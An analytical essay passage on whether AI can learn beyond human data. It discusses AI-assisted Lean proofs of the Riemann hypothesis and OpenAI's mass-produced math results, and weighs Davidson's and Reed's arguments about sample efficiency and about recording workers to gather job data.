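On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, which he found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can check that every step follows from the ones before. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

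No one could have collected this proof from human experts, because none of them had it. It is a clear case of data above the human-quality ceiling, and a developer can now train on it. It also suggests a way to deal with the paradigm tax, since AI can produce a lot of correct material on a subject that people haven't written about. But one very long proof is much less varied than the tutorials, questions and programs that models learned about the Transformer from.

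The proof still depended on people. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge chose where to look, moving from an easier setting to one that might let him combine two ideas, though he says an essential idea near the end came from Claude. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) reports a number theorist's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

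People also supplied the standard of success, a short definition that was enough for software to check millions of lines. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a check of all 175,187 files that found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

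OpenAI's systems have needed less expert guidance. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how about 10,000 agents working at once proved that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down. They took 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and staff shared the most useful ideas among groups of agents.

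A month later OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof and only 21% were counterexamples. Most were general arguments, so the model did more than search for counterexamples. The paper on its best-known result, an important step towards the Riemann hypothesis, introduces a new technique but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

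The model produced publishable results on about 9% of the problems. Where a checker exists, even that low a success rate is enough to produce training data, because the developer can keep the correct proofs and discard the rest. In a field without a checker, someone would have to judge which results were good, and a model trained on a poor judge's choices would learn to produce whatever that judge approves of.

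AI research falls between these cases. A training run shows whether a new method lowers the loss, much as Lean shows whether a proof is valid, but a large run can take weeks and cost millions of dollars. No run can quickly show which line of research will matter in two years. The mathematical results therefore support Davidson's argument most strongly for the parts of AI research that have cheap, reliable tests, such as making code run faster or improving small models.

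They are weaker evidence about the rest of the economy, because the number of correct answers can rise quickly without an equal rise in their practical effects. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's 372 results, though he expected some to follow. AI also finds many checkable answers in software security. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (METR, 2026) reported in August that databases of flaws that attackers have exploited were growing much more slowly than databases of known flaws.

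### Learning to learn from digital tasks

Davidson's argument about the wider economy depends on distinguishing a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either game. The Transformer began as a design for text and now also handles images, sound and robot control. Davidson therefore expects that if AI discovers a very efficient learning algorithm on digital tasks, the algorithm will also work on physical and social tasks, even though the network trained on digital tasks won't know how to do them.

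He sees several ways to reach human-level sample efficiency, and thinks some combination will work. One is better training from scratch, though he is unsure about it. Another is for AI to learn within a long working session without changing its parameters, which he thinks would require a model to store its intermediate reasoning as numbers instead of words. AI could also make synthetic data from a few real examples, or search for entirely new designs.

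Reed objects that researchers can't choose between two learning algorithms without a varied set of real problems to test them on. Davidson proposes a test that partly answers this objection. A laboratory would develop an algorithm on mathematics and code, then try it on very different digital tasks, such as specialised accounting software, the game World of Warcraft and government IT systems. If the algorithm worked on those tasks, it would probably work on physical ones too.

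Davidson's historical examples offer only limited reassurance, because they are all successes. Magic found that many changes that improve tiny language models don't improve large ones, even when the subject stays the same. AlphaZero also depends on rules that give every game a clear result. Davidson points out that human learning evolved for hunting and gathering and now copes with string theory, but that is transfer from the physical world to abstract subjects, and his argument needs the reverse. The Transformer's spread from text to robots is a better example, although robots that use it have needed many hours of recordings.

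So researchers can probably improve sample efficiency using digital tasks alone, and the experiments with fixed amounts of text have already done so on a small scale. Nobody has shown that such improvements are large enough to match people's sample efficiency, or that they carry over fully to work with slow and ambiguous feedback. Reed's objection that no learner can do anything with zero data is correct, but it doesn't contradict Davidson, who expects AI companies to collect the missing data once they have the algorithm.

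### Recording people at work

Davidson suggests that, for each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head cameras. In four months they would produce more than 300 years of experience (1,000 × 4/12 = 333 years). If each person works 2,000 hours a year, that is about 670,000 hours, two-thirds the size of the largest video collection made for training robots.

At the prices quoted in China for capturing and preparing robot video, this would cost about $60 million to $80 million per job, not counting the workers' pay. Screen recordings should be cheaper. Covering 1,000 jobs would take a million people and, at the same prices, $60 billion to $80 billion. The largest AI companies could probably raise that much if they expected to automate those jobs.

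The time is harder to reduce. Recording many workers in parallel can capture thousands of ordinary days, but four months of recordings can't show how a two-year project turned out. Davidson accepts that skills specific to one role would take longer, because AI would have to shadow the one person who does the job. His four-month figure also excludes the time needed to recruit workers, agree terms and record again if the first recordings are inadequate.

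Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the work, AI would need months of recordings to begin, and the first attempt would fail. McIntyre thinks such recordings are too unstructured for current training methods. Davidson's schedule assumes that AI has already learned to use messy data as well as people do. In that case, 333 years of experience is more than enough for most jobs, but collecting the recordings faster may not help much if AI still lacks that ability.

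Companies may also refuse to take part, since their private data often protects them from competitors. Davidson thinks that AI companies could pay enough to change their minds, or train a separate model for each company and keep competitors from using it. But he gives an example in which a firm earns more by refusing. Three firms that supply bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry earns $9, or $3 each. If one holds out, the industry earns only $5, but the holdout can take $4 of it. Each firm does best by being the last to sell, so a deal that would benefit all of them may not happen.

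Davidson nevertheless guesses that AI will learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, because firms that refuse will lose to their competitors. This seems too fast for work with long projects, strict regulation or few competitors. A year is much more plausible for common office work, where tasks are short and software can record every step.

### Common ground and possible tests

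Davidson and Reed reach different conclusions but agree on several points. Both expect AI to need real-world data before it can do most jobs, and neither thinks superintelligence is impossible. Reed accepts that an AI company could build its own factories and fit the workers with cameras and motion sensors. He sees this as the slow, expensive involvement in the economy that his argument predicts, while Davidson expects similar recordings to take a few months. Both sides in Transformer's account also accept that some experiments will take a long time however capable AI becomes. Showing that a drug slows ageing, for instance, might take 60 years.

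Their main disagreement is about how much real-world data a well-designed learner needs. Davidson's view would be weaker if AI researchers found methods that learned new programming languages from a tenth as many examples, but still needed about as many examples as before for unfamiliar work such as negotiating contracts. His view on acceleration would be weaker if, after AI had taken over most research and with compute held fixed, each equal gain in efficiency took longer than the last.

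Reed's claim would be weaker if a model trained almost entirely on digital tasks learned an unfamiliar trade from a few hundred hours of recordings and then satisfied real customers. The company would have to run this test before it deployed the model widely in that trade, because otherwise the model could have learned the skill from the practice that Reed says is necessary.
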